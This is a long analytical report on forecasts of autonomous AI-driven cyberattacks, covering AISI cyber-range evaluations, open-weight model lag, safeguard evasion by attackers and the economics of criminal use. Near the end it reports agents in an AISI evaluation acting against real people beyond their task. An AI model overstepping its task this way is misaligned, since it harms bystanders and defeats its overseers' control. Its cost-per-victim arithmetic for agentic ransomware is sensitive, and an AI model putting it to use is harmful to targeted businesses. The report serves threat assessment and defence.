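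### How the wording changes the result

SecurityWeek quoted Freeman alongside the NCSC and remarked that both could be right. The breach Freeman forecast only had to be "significantly advanced" by an autonomous system, while the attack the NCSC described had to be automated, end-to-end and advanced. An event could therefore meet Freeman's criterion but not the NCSC's.

The table below applies the four main conditions to the four strongest candidates for a fully automated attack. None of the candidates meets every condition.

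| Event | Advanced? | End-to-end? | Against a major enterprise? | Without a human during the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Probably | Yes, up to sorting the stolen data | Possibly | No, operators approved key steps |
| JADEPUFFER, first attack | No | Yes | Not shown | Probably |
| exploit_agent | Arguably | No, Google claimed only entry | Not shown | Yes, for the steps it covered |
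| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Arguably | Not as a crime for profit | Arguably | Nobody asked for the break-in, but people set up the test |

GTG-1002 fulfills the forecast if the forecaster drops the condition "without a human". JADEPUFFER fulfills it if the forecaster keeps that condition but drops "advanced" and "major enterprise". Dropping "end-to-end" makes exploit_agent count too, which is how some newspapers came to announce the first fully automated attack in November 2026.

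"Without a human" is the least clear of the four, because forecasters differed on which human choices it covers. Freeman called his system fully autonomous but described a single operator pointing a swarm of agents at a target, so a person would still pick the victim. The NCSC's "in the loop" suggests a person who supervises while the attack runs. Axios counted preparing the tools and tricking the model as human involvement. Flores used the phrase "without human input" but did not say whether typing the goal counts as input. If it does, no attack that an operator requested could qualify.

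### One forecast against the milestones

Trend Micro's ransomware prediction shows how much a correct forecast can leave out. On the generous reading, it needs only one attack that scans, exploits and extorts with minimal human input. JADEPUFFER's first attack meets that standard, and probably milestone 1 as well, since nobody seems to have stepped in.

The attack does not reach milestones 2 to 5. Sysdig saw no sign that the agent chose its victim. The agent decided which databases to destroy first, which is part of milestone 3, but as far as anyone knows the operator had already chosen extortion. There is no evidence that the operation paid for itself or continued without its operator, who soon came back with better software.

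The evidence from this attack is that one criminal could leave an agent alone for a while, but the results were bad enough that the criminal took back some of the decisions. Although the prediction came true, the attack doesn't show that ransomware no longer needs criminals to direct it.

### Why forecasters lean early or late

Security companies have reasons to forecast fully automated attacks early, since such predictions can help them sell automated AI defences. Trend Micro, which sells security software, wrote that defenders would need "agentic AI defensive platforms". Lumu's *Cybersecurity Predictions 2026* claimed that the adversaries of 2026 would "no longer be human operators" and called older kinds of defence obsolete. However, South Korean police arrested seven human suspects over the ARTEX attacks.

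These companies lose little when they are wrong. Few customers go back to last year's predictions, while a company that was right can quote itself. Most vendors also give no probabilities. If "will" means 95 per cent, a wrong forecast has a Brier score of about 0.90, far worse than the 0.49 the NCSC would have received if its forecast had been wrong, but nobody keeps these scores. Forecasters can also protect themselves with loose wording. Forrester, a research firm, told clients to expect "near autonomous" attacks by a nation state in 2026 and gave GTG-1002 as a recent example, so the event it predicted had more or less already happened.

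In BetaNews' *Cyber experts warn AI will accelerate attacks and overwhelm defenders in 2026*, Sysdig's founder, Loris Degioanni, expected AI to become central to both attack and defence. Sysdig then reported the first agentic ransomware. Its claims call for care because it also sells protection against such threats. However, Sysdig also disclosed that the key was lost and the payment address was doubtful, which makes the attack look less impressive.

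AI developers' warnings can serve their policy interests. When Anthropic's Logan Graham warned Congress in December 2025 about cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale, he also planned to ask for tighter limits on adversaries' access to advanced AI chips, according to Axios. He may well hold both views sincerely, but the warning supports the request.

Agencies have more reason to be cautious. If the NCSC had told every British business to prepare for fully autonomous attacks in 2025, many would have spent money on the wrong problem and trusted the next warning less. It would also look bad if it dismissed a threat that then arrived. The word "unlikely" protects the agency from both risks, because an agency that gives an event roughly a one in three chance can defend its forecast whether or not the event happens. The published scale limits this protection by tying the word to a range of probabilities.

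These incentives don't explain everything. Staff of a security company wrote the Finnish study, and it predicted that autonomous attacks would arrive later than they did. The staff were working for an agency and had no product to launch with the study, but they may also have underestimated how fast models would improve, as many people did in 2022. Newspapers have incentives too. Google and Trend Micro both published milder claims than the press reported, although Flores himself supplied the strongest sentence about Trend Micro's forecast.

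### Wording that could be scored

A forecast that somebody can score has to name the human choices that will be missing, the stage at which they will be missing, and the evidence that will settle the question. For milestone 1, it might read:

> During a named calendar year, an AI agent will break into an organisation without its consent and steal data, destroy data or demand money. An operator will have intended a crime, but nobody will message the agent or approve a step between its first access and that harm. A company or agency will publish a log covering those steps within six months of the end of the year.

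The clause about the operator excludes accidents like OpenAI's, which should have their own forecast under milestone 6. The six months allow for delays in publication, since Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and published its account in November. A forecast of milestone 2 would also require that no person named the victim, supplied a list containing it or wrote a rule that selected it, with the agent's instructions as evidence. A forecast could define "major enterprise" by a minimum revenue, but "advanced" is harder to define. One crude test is whether the attack used a flaw that had no fix at the time, though skilled attackers often prefer to use a stolen password.

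Forecasters should also say whether they mean one attack or a share of all attacks, and give a probability that allows for missing evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that such an attack will happen, and a 50 per cent chance that investigators would obtain and publish a good enough log if it did. The forecast for a documented attack should then be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. Even for JADEPUFFER, the best example there is, Sysdig could only infer that nobody was guiding the agent, so a strict judge might refuse to count it.

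## What cyber evaluations predict

Freeman, Trend Micro and the NCSC all forecast from judgement, whereas evaluators use measurements. They set a model a hacking task in a closed environment, record how far it gets, repeat the test on each new model and project the trend forward. These projections cannot date the first crime with a nominal operator, because that also depends on someone launching an agent and leaving it alone. But an agent that needs a person's help to get through a network cannot run an intrusion unattended, so the measurements do limit how soon such a crime could happen.

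### Measuring tasks in hours

The most useful series comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. AISI's May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, uses a success rate of 80 per cent.

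AISI tests models on self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a security weakness. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. It then calculates a model's time horizon from its successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

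Each attempt can use at most 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI acknowledges that this tight limit understates what models can do, but a fixed limit makes old and new models comparable. Without the limit, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon for them.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

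The 4.7-month figure does not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each earlier model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering.

### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon is h today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be h × 2^(t/d). Setting that equal to a target horizon T and solving for t gives

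t = d × log₂(T / h).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present horizon and the target. Going from 1 hour to 40 hours takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 doublings. That is about 43 months at 8 months per doubling, and about 25 months at 4.7. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 between November and February, which moved the projected date about a year and a half closer.

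| Target horizon | Doublings from 1 hour | Months at 4.7 per doubling | Months at 8 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (a working day) | 3.0 | 14 | 24 |
| 20 hours | 4.3 | 20 | 35 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 5.3 | 25 | 43 |
| 4,800 hours (ten people for three months) | 12.2 | 57 | 98 |

The one-hour start is a round number for illustration. If a model starts at two hours instead, it reaches the target only one doubling sooner. An error in the doubling time affects every doubling, so it matters more the further away the target is.

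The target is the hardest of the three numbers to choose because crimes have no standard length. The 4,800 hours in the last row is a rough translation of IAPS's standard for a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent. It probably puts the date too late, because ten copies of an agent can work in parallel, as ten hackers do, so no single chain of work needs to be that long.

Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon in September 2025, the formula gives a horizon of 8 hours in August 2027, after 4.9 doublings of 4.7 months each. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was already solving all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt. The comparison is a little unfair because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its day, but even a starting horizon four times as long would have put the date in November 2026, half a year late.

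AISI has only six tasks and few human timings for them, and the longest task takes an expert 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth after AISI lifted the token limit, so the tasks can no longer distinguish between the best models or be used to estimate a 40-hour horizon. AISI describes the fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

### The Last Ones

Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test longer attacks than the short tasks do. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Models get up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the limit for the short tasks.

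According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC reported at the end of March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, nearly six times as many steps as eighteen months earlier, for about £65 an attempt. None had finished a whole attack. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had finished one, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

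In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3. Luck can change a score out of ten considerably. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would score 3 or fewer about a quarter of the time, and 6 or more about as often. Better evidence of improvement came from Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial site, which the newer version of Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the April version never completed.

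The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real company's network in ways that matter to a criminal. Nobody defends it, it has no defensive software, and an agent loses nothing by setting off alerts. Its designers also built a route through it. The missing defenses matter more because the NCSC found in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In April AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access.

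The range also covers only part of a crime. The agent starts with access to the network and stops once it controls the network, so the range does not test breaking in from outside, demanding money or cashing out. Even completing the range every time would not show that a model could meet milestone 1.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, gave it the protections a careful company would have, and did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

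On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, while an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

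The models had one objective, to recover the stored form of an administrator's password, and received no hints. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. In February, the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had described agents' trouble with simple errors. An agent that works alone for 42 hours and succeeds every time has largely overcome that trouble, at least in a setting like this one.

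The setting favoured the models, though. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and the network had automated defences but no people watching it. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. A router error also let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first. They had no passwords but effectively started inside the network, so Zero Energy was little better than The Last Ones as a test of breaking in from outside.

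In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

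AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026, but progress was still faster than predicted, as the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reported. AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow, and it called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). So recent extrapolations in this field have predicted advances later than they happened, as the Finnish study of 2022 did. Assuming a much shorter doubling time to correct for this would be rash, because the new trend would be based on only two or three jumps.

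### Why criminals can live with failure

AISI's bar of 80 per cent suits somebody who needs a particular task done. A criminal with a long list of possible victims can manage with much less. If an attack has n steps and the agent succeeds at each with probability p, then without any chance to recover from a mistake it completes the attack with probability

pⁿ.

If each step of a 32-step task independently has a 95 per cent chance of success, the whole task succeeds about 19 per cent of the time. Raising the chance per step to 99 per cent raises the overall rate to about 72 per cent. Allowing one independent retry of each failed step would increase these overall rates to about 92 per cent and 99.7 per cent.

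| Success rate per step | 32 steps, no recovery | 32 steps, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

An agent that notices its mistakes can make a fair number of them and still finish, which is why the 31-second repair in the JADEPUFFER attack was more important than it looked. However, some steps are harder than others, and models tend to stall at particular ones, where retrying helps less.

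The formula can also be used to calculate the success rate per step from the completion rate. Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 correspond to a success rate of about 96.3 per cent per step, and the later 6 in 10 to about 98.4 per cent. A gain of about two percentage points per step doubled the completion rate, so modest improvements in a model can look like sudden leaps on a range with many steps.

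An agent that fails about one step in nine and cannot recover would complete only 2 per cent of its attacks. It would be nearly useless to a spy who wants the files of one ministry, but a criminal who used it against 1,000 companies could expect 20 victims. At $85 an attempt, roughly AISI's cost for a full run of The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6, 1,000 attempts would cost $85,000, or $4,250 for each success, which many ransoms would cover.

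However, besides using up computing, each failure may alert a defender, get an account closed or leave traces for the police. If one failed attack in a thousand led investigators to the operator (an invented figure), the 980 failures would give the operator a 62 per cent chance of being caught. Unreliable agents therefore suit criminals who can hide well or whose own police leave them alone. AISI's ranges don't measure this risk, since an agent can set off every alarm on The Last Ones and still pass.

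### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Developers also publish thresholds meant to trigger precautions. In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, summarised the level as the ability to find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities across hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed public access and tightened its internal controls.

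That description fits part of milestone 1. The model acts without a person approving each step, but the description covers only the break-in, not the theft, damage or demand that follows. A model could meet it while attacking only companies its operator had named, so meeting it doesn't show whether the agent chooses its own victims or the kind of crime. The description also doesn't require the agent to pay for its own servers or carry on after an arrest.

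The Critical level also requires more capability than criminals need. JADEPUFFER's agent and exploit_agent both relied on publicly known flaws. A criminal who attacks badly protected businesses has little use for a model that can find new flaws in well-protected ones. Unattended crime against easy targets can therefore begin well before models reach the Critical level, as JADEPUFFER's first attack suggests.

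Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some developers' announcements about dangerous models serve partly to attract investment, and OpenAI was rating its own product. Outsiders' tests mostly support the rating. AISI considered the models' behaviour on Zero Energy consistent with it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used real software and hardware as targets and found that success on "hard" tasks rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with Astra. Neither model solved any task in the top grade, "elite". Some hardened systems are evidently still beyond Astra, and the designation means more if the threshold requires it to defeat many such systems rather than only some.

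### When criminals could have such models

Criminals cannot download the Astra models, and the public versions run with the safeguards that AISI had switched off for its tests. Criminals can get closer to the capability AISI tested by waiting for an open-weight model that matches it or by stealing access to the original models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. It compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with older closed models. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On the cyber ranges, it got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),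 which tests models for the American government, also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities comparable to Opus 4.6's in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. In a joint evaluation with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. Opus 4.6, a model five months older, reached a similar 16 steps. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed reported, so anyone with enough hardware can now run a model that has finished the range unaided.

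If open models lag by four to seven months, they would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. Haigh used a lag of four to six months and expected comparable open models during 2027. Criminals would then need time to build tools around them, though perhaps not much, since they were using ARTEX by the month after its release.

These dates could easily be too early. AISI warned that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. On one benchmark of exploit writing, the best closed models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. An open model can trail by a few months on routine work and by much longer on the hardest skills. Developers may also stop publishing their strongest models.

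Open-weight models have other advantages for criminals. AISI estimated that a full cyber range run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, although V4-Pro got less far than the others. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests. Nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, and its developer cannot see how people use it.

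A thief with a customer's key can use a closed model as soon as the customer can. But the thief gets the public version, with refusals and developer monitoring that AISI's figures leave out. According to AISI, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, an attacker would still have to get past those safeguards, obtain initial access and then avoid or outpace any security team. GTG-1002's operators got past a commercial model's safeguards, but GTG-50020 never reached the unreleased Claude model it was after.

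Access of this kind can also end suddenly. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for all customers worldwide at short notice. Anyone running a criminal operation on stolen keys would have lost those models too. An operation meant to outlast its operator would be safer on an open-weight model, even a weaker one.

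In the near term, criminals probably have to choose between strong monitored models and weaker unmonitored ones. If the lag stays the same, the unmonitored models should be able to handle ranges like The Last Ones reliably by early 2027, and something like Zero Energy later that year.

### Ability and direction

Even a perfect score on Zero Energy would not show whether a model could choose its own target and objective. AISI chose both and left the methods to the models, which is level 3 on Saito and colleagues' scale. The test shows that nobody had to direct the agent between the first step and the last. A criminal might still want to, since AISI noted that human steering could improve the results, though it did not measure by how much.

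The ranges also provide little evidence about the tendencies that the screening test depends on. A simulated company with one objective has no bystanders to harm or spare, and no hospital among the possible victims. Two models with the same perfect score could behave quite differently if told only to make money. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave better in a test than it would for a criminal.

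Comparing the choices several models make under the same vague instructions, as screening requires, would come closer to answering the question. AISI's own testing exposed such choices only by accident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. The institute paused its highest-risk tests after reporting the incident in August. A time horizon in hours, however long, cannot predict such choices.

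## Forecasts still open, and why criminals might keep humans involved

A capable AI agent can carry out crimes unattended, but a criminal still has to decide to let it run unsupervised. Several organisations have published forecasts for 2027 and 2028, and few of these forecasts mention that decision.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Google's forecast has the earliest deadline. On 16 November 2026, the company expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, or between mid-February and mid-May 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's report of the forecast gives neither a probability nor a definition of "fully autonomous". The definition matters because attackers still have to give current frameworks like ARTEX a target and an objective, as SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* explains. A sophisticated attack of this kind might fulfil the forecast even though a person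 chose the victim.

Google also made a looser prediction. Help Net Security quotes its researchers as telling readers that, as tools and models improve, they should expect "not only reduced human involvement in these operations but also increased stealth and sophistication". This prediction has no deadline, and a very small drop in human involvement would make it true.

ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* (August 2026) forecasts that the next agentic ransomware campaign that investigators attribute will likely come from "a previously unknown or low-reputation threat actor cluster" and not from one of the ten biggest groups. ZeroFox expects inexperienced criminals to test such agents carelessly and get noticed, while established crews develop them in private and wait until they are reliable. The forecast could therefore come true even if a large crew had been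 using an agent unnoticed for a year. ZeroFox accepts this, and thinks the visible cases probably understate how far the best operators have got.

ZeroFox also thinks agents will very likely reshape the work of ransomware affiliates within six to twelve months, between February and August 2027. It bases its timing on earlier innovations, which typically spread from one operator to a few imitators and then to most affiliates in 12 to 18 months. The Maze group began stealing files as well as encrypting them in late 2019, and at least 15 ransomware families had copied it by the end of 2020. Ransomware as a service took about three years to dominate the market. Both examples are innovations that succeeded, though, and a fair estimate would also count the ones criminals tried and dropped.

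To check its forecast, ZeroFox is watching for a packaged attack agent advertised on a reputable criminal forum, a lasting fall in the price of stolen AI access, and agentic ransomware from someone other than JADEPUFFER. By August it had seen no packaged agent for sale. That absence is harder to interpret because ARTEX's developer gave it away, and criminals have little reason to buy what they can download. A complete ransomware kit would have to do more than ARTEX does, such as storing the encryption key and dealing with the victim.

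In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) divides his forecast for 2026 to 2028 into three periods. In the first six months, he expects more convincing phishing and quicker use of published flaws. Between six and 18 months, he expects semi-autonomous scouting and help with combining exploits. Between 18 and 36 months, he expects criminal services to sell packaged agent workflows, more attackers to run multi-step campaigns, and capable groups to use AI to find flaws and write exploits.

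Koch gives no probabilities, and some developments he forecast for his last period happened early. Exploit_agent was already writing exploits in 2026, and ARTEX was already letting novices run complicated operations. But Koch thinks advanced intrusions still depend on the operator's judgement, and he could be right about that even if his timetable is too slow.

The NCSC's newest forecasts date from 3 November 2026, when it released its annual review and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment with projections to 2028. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* quotes the agency as calling it "highly likely" that criminals seeking money will use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade association techUK, has "likely" instead. On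 the NCSC's probability scale, "likely" means about 55 to 75 per cent and "highly likely" about 80 to 90. "Highly likely" is probably the agency's own wording, because Infosecurity Magazine puts it in quotation marks.

Earlier in the year, the agency had judged that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Both forecasts could come true with people in full control. For example, a crew could choose a hospital and approve every step while using a program that rewrites itself with a model's help. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Attackers can get these benefits while still choosing their victims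 themselves.

### Why operators might withdraw

Koch says AI agents cause "attack compression", which he defines as a reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination an attacker needs to complete a step. Each reduction also gives the operator a reason to do less.

Speed matters most when criminals compete to exploit a newly fixed flaw, because the first intruder may lock the others out, as exploit_agent's operator seemed equipped to do. An operator who wants to approve each break-in will lose some of these races because they have to sleep. Google said in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that "human latency is leaving the attack chain".

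For a single victim, though, approval takes little time. GTG-1002's operators spent minutes on each of their few decisions. Suppose a criminal makes five decisions per victim at ten minutes each. One person could handle twenty victims in a few days, with about 17 hours of attention. A thousand victims would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. A criminal who wants that many victims must therefore hire people, approve actions without checking them, or let the AI act without approval.

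Cost has limited how many attacks anyone could run, and in September 2026 Google still called the price of the best models and the computing power to run them one of the main barriers for attackers, Help Net Security reported. Theft weakens that barrier. Google found underground shops, which it calls "LLM Mixers", that sell stolen access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. An attempt using 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for its cyber ranges, would therefore cost between $10 and $2,500. The cheapest access probably buys a weaker model, but failed attempts at that price cost little. The customers whose accounts the thieves use pay far more. In some cases Google's investigators found fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a single day.

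Less skilled criminals have another reason to let an agent work unsupervised, which is that they have little to add. ZeroFox thinks a shortage of expertise has been the main limit on the number of ransomware attacks. Affiliates are typically good at one or two stages of an attack, and many give up partway through an intrusion. If an agent can do the stages a beginner can't, the beginner can complete the attack. But a beginner who can't judge the agent's proposals has little control over the attack, even if they approve every proposal.

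Finally, an operator who does less may be harder to catch. They log in less often and need fewer accomplices, whom the police might arrest and persuade to talk. This advantage is easy to overestimate, because agents keep notes that a human accomplice might refuse to write. In 2026, Google found an attack server open to the internet, which exposed the agents' instruction and knowledge files. The server soon became a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys.

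### What criminals have done with AI so far

If these savings were as large as they look, criminals ought to be talking about them. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for such talk in CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They asked how criminals regarded generative AI, whether they had adopted it, and whether it helped beginners or mainly made experienced people more productive. They studied the everyday criminal underground, leaving out state hackers and serious organised crime.

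They found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption from it. AI had made the most difference in schemes that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search rankings, running social media bots and some romance scams. Many of these make little money per victim and need little attention. Among people who wrote code, AI mostly replaced pasting in other people's code, checking for errors and looking up commands, and it mostly helped those who were already skilled. Beginners found that coding assistants offered little that ready-made scripts didn't.

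Hughes and colleagues also found that people overstate the role of "Dark AI", chatbots without safeguards that supposedly teach hacking. Newcomers join these forums for company and a sense of identity as much as for knowledge. Most criminals who adopted AI used mainstream products, and the researchers found encouraging evidence that those products' safeguards were limiting harm.

Hughes and colleagues explain slow adoption by treating cybercrime as a collection of small start-ups. A new technique has to get past barriers to entry, find a way to grow and overcome bottlenecks. It spreads while defenders are weak or absent, and stops spreading when too many criminals compete for the same resources. Few techniques get that far, because criminals have no investors to carry them through early failures and the police take some of the skilled people out of the business. Laboratory results are therefore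 a poor guide to what criminals will do. Hughes and colleagues give the example of Rowhammer, a complicated attack that researchers have studied but criminals largely ignore. For the same reason, the success of some models on AISI's Zero Energy range is a poor guide to how criminals will use them.

The study describes two hypothetical futures that mark the most and least change its authors consider plausible. They call the one with the least change "Vibercrime", after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. In this future, skilled criminals become somewhat more productive but spend some of the time they save checking the code. Less skilled ones flood the market with fragile tools they don't understand. Criminals still make money in much the same ways.

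The most extreme scenario is the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name from the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell*. In this scenario, a customer buys a "crime gang in a box" and runs it for passive income. Semi-autonomous agents do work that several specialist groups used to do, and rival systems compete for infected machines, servers and customers. Hughes and colleagues do not expect even this scenario to remove human labour entirely, because improvised tools break, the police and technology companies respond, and criminals attack each other.

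However, people can work for a criminal business without directing its crimes. Someone who spends all day restarting servers and replacing blocked accounts for a box that chooses its own victims is close to being a nominal operator. The box's author might direct the crimes instead through fixed rules, as Morris did with his worm. If the author left those choices to a model, nobody would be directing the crimes, no matter how many people the business employed.

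Forum posts are an incomplete record of how criminals use AI, so they may not support the most pessimistic readings of the study. Skilled crews have no reason to discuss a private tool. ZeroFox says its own monitoring shows the trade in unrestricted chatbots and stolen access well but is poor at detecting agents that a group builds for itself. A rise in posts also does not necessarily mean a rise in use. ZeroFox cites research by the security company Halcyon that counted 38 posts about AI on criminal forums and channels in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026.

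Vibercrime also appears to conflict with the FBI, which describes ARTEX as usable by people with minimal expertise. Both could be right, because a beginner using a coding assistant has to know what to do with the code, while a beginner using ARTEX only has to state an objective. Whether Vibercrime remains the better description probably depends on how well agents like ARTEX work for people who couldn't do the job themselves.

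### Why operators might stay

Google writes that the frameworks criminals use now "trade stealth for velocity", leaving identifiable traffic and traces in code, and it has written detection rules specifically for ARTEX. A person can slow an agent down or choose a less noticeable way in to avoid detection. This matters most against companies that watch their networks. Google expects stealth to improve, so it may matter less each year.

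Mistakes hurt extortionists more than thieves, because victims pay only if paying seems likely to work. JADEPUFFER's lost key was one of several such failures. ZeroFox describes Sicarii, a 2026 ransomware program in which AI reportedly introduced a bug that made recovery impossible even with a working decryption tool. An earlier group, FunkSec, used AI to help write its ransomware and claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024, but it handled its keys so badly that the security company Avast could publish a free decryption tool. Large crews such as Qilin and Akira have more to lose from such failures, and ZeroFox expects them to use agents for parts of an attack while people keep control of negotiation.

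In June 2026 the security company Sophos described a group that had already divided the work this way. The attackers used coordinated agents to develop and test ransomware until it evaded security products, but people still handled its deployment and the negotiations. In the JADEPUFFER case, by contrast, a person set up the operation and an agent carried out the attack. According to ZeroFox, Sysdig told journalists that a human had chosen the victim and supplied the servers, which Sysdig's own report had left uncertain.

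But criminals can guard against botched ransoms without watching the attack. They can test the encryption beforehand, fix the program and let an agent deploy it, much as JADEPUFFER's operator seems to have done the second time. Fear of mistakes therefore gives operators a reason to make more choices in advance, but only a weak reason to supervise the intrusion.

Payment is harder to automate. According to Hughes and colleagues, a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses is the dull work of administration, customer management and cashing out, which the police and payment providers try to obstruct. An agent could do much of the administration. It would have more trouble with a launderer who keeps the money, since criminals can't sue each other and must rely on reputation or threats. Here, an operator with years of contacts has an advantage over even a capable model.

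Operators also have to consider which victims will attract police attention. The DarkSide ransomware brand shut down after an affiliate attacked Colonial Pipeline. A person reviewing a target list can remove hospitals and fuel companies. Instructing an AI agent to avoid such victims may also work, but only if the agent recognises them.

### When a person is worth the trouble

Manky (2026), in *AI, trusted access, criminal services are changing the outlook for defenders*, writes for the security company Fortinet that criminals' adoption of AI will depend partly on whether it produces useful results at an attractive cost. The same test applies to human attention. Suppose that attention costs a criminal c per victim, raises the chance of payment by Δp and lowers the chance of arrest by Δq. If R is the payment and L is what an arrest would cost the criminal, keeping a person involved is worthwhile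 when

Δp × R + Δq × L > c.

This example leaves out the police by setting Δq to zero. It assumes that attention costs $50 per victim and raises the chance of payment by one percentage point. Both figures are invented, as is the $20 value of a stolen key. The other two amounts are ransom demands that ZeroFox reports, one being FunkSec's average and the other the top of the range for the extortionist Anthropic caught in August 2025. Demands overstate what victims pay.

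| Crime | Possible payment | Gain from attention | Worth $50 of attention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing and reselling an AI key | $20 | $0.20 | No |
| Extorting a small firm | $10,000 | $100 | Yes, narrowly |
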